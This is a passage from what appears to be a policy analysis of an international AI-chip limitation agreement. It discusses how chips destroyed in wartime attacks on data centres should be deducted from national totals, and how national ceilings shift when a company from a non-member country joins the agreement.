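Article 1 has a gap when chips are destroyed in war. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. If an attack destroyed 10,000 of the 30,000 H100-equivalents in the American company's data centre, they would stay in the American total until somebody certified the loss, and inspectors may be slow to visit a site that is still under fire. Until then, the United States could not use that room under its limit for replacements.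 A provisional deduction would be fairer, but a dishonest operator could use it to write off chips and move them elsewhere. To guard against this, the secretariat could wait for satellite pictures to confirm the damage before granting the deduction, and restore the chips to the total if any of their serial numbers turned up again.

Under the rule for companies from outside the agreement, the 12,000 chips that N's company runs count toward Saudi Arabia's ceiling. When N joins, they no longer do, so Saudi Arabia can install another 12,000. If N's new ceiling also includes the original chips, the total allowed under the agreement rises by 12,000 without anyone having decided that it should. The obvious correction is to cut the Saudi ceiling by 12,000, but Saudi Arabia would no doubt want compensation for agreeing.
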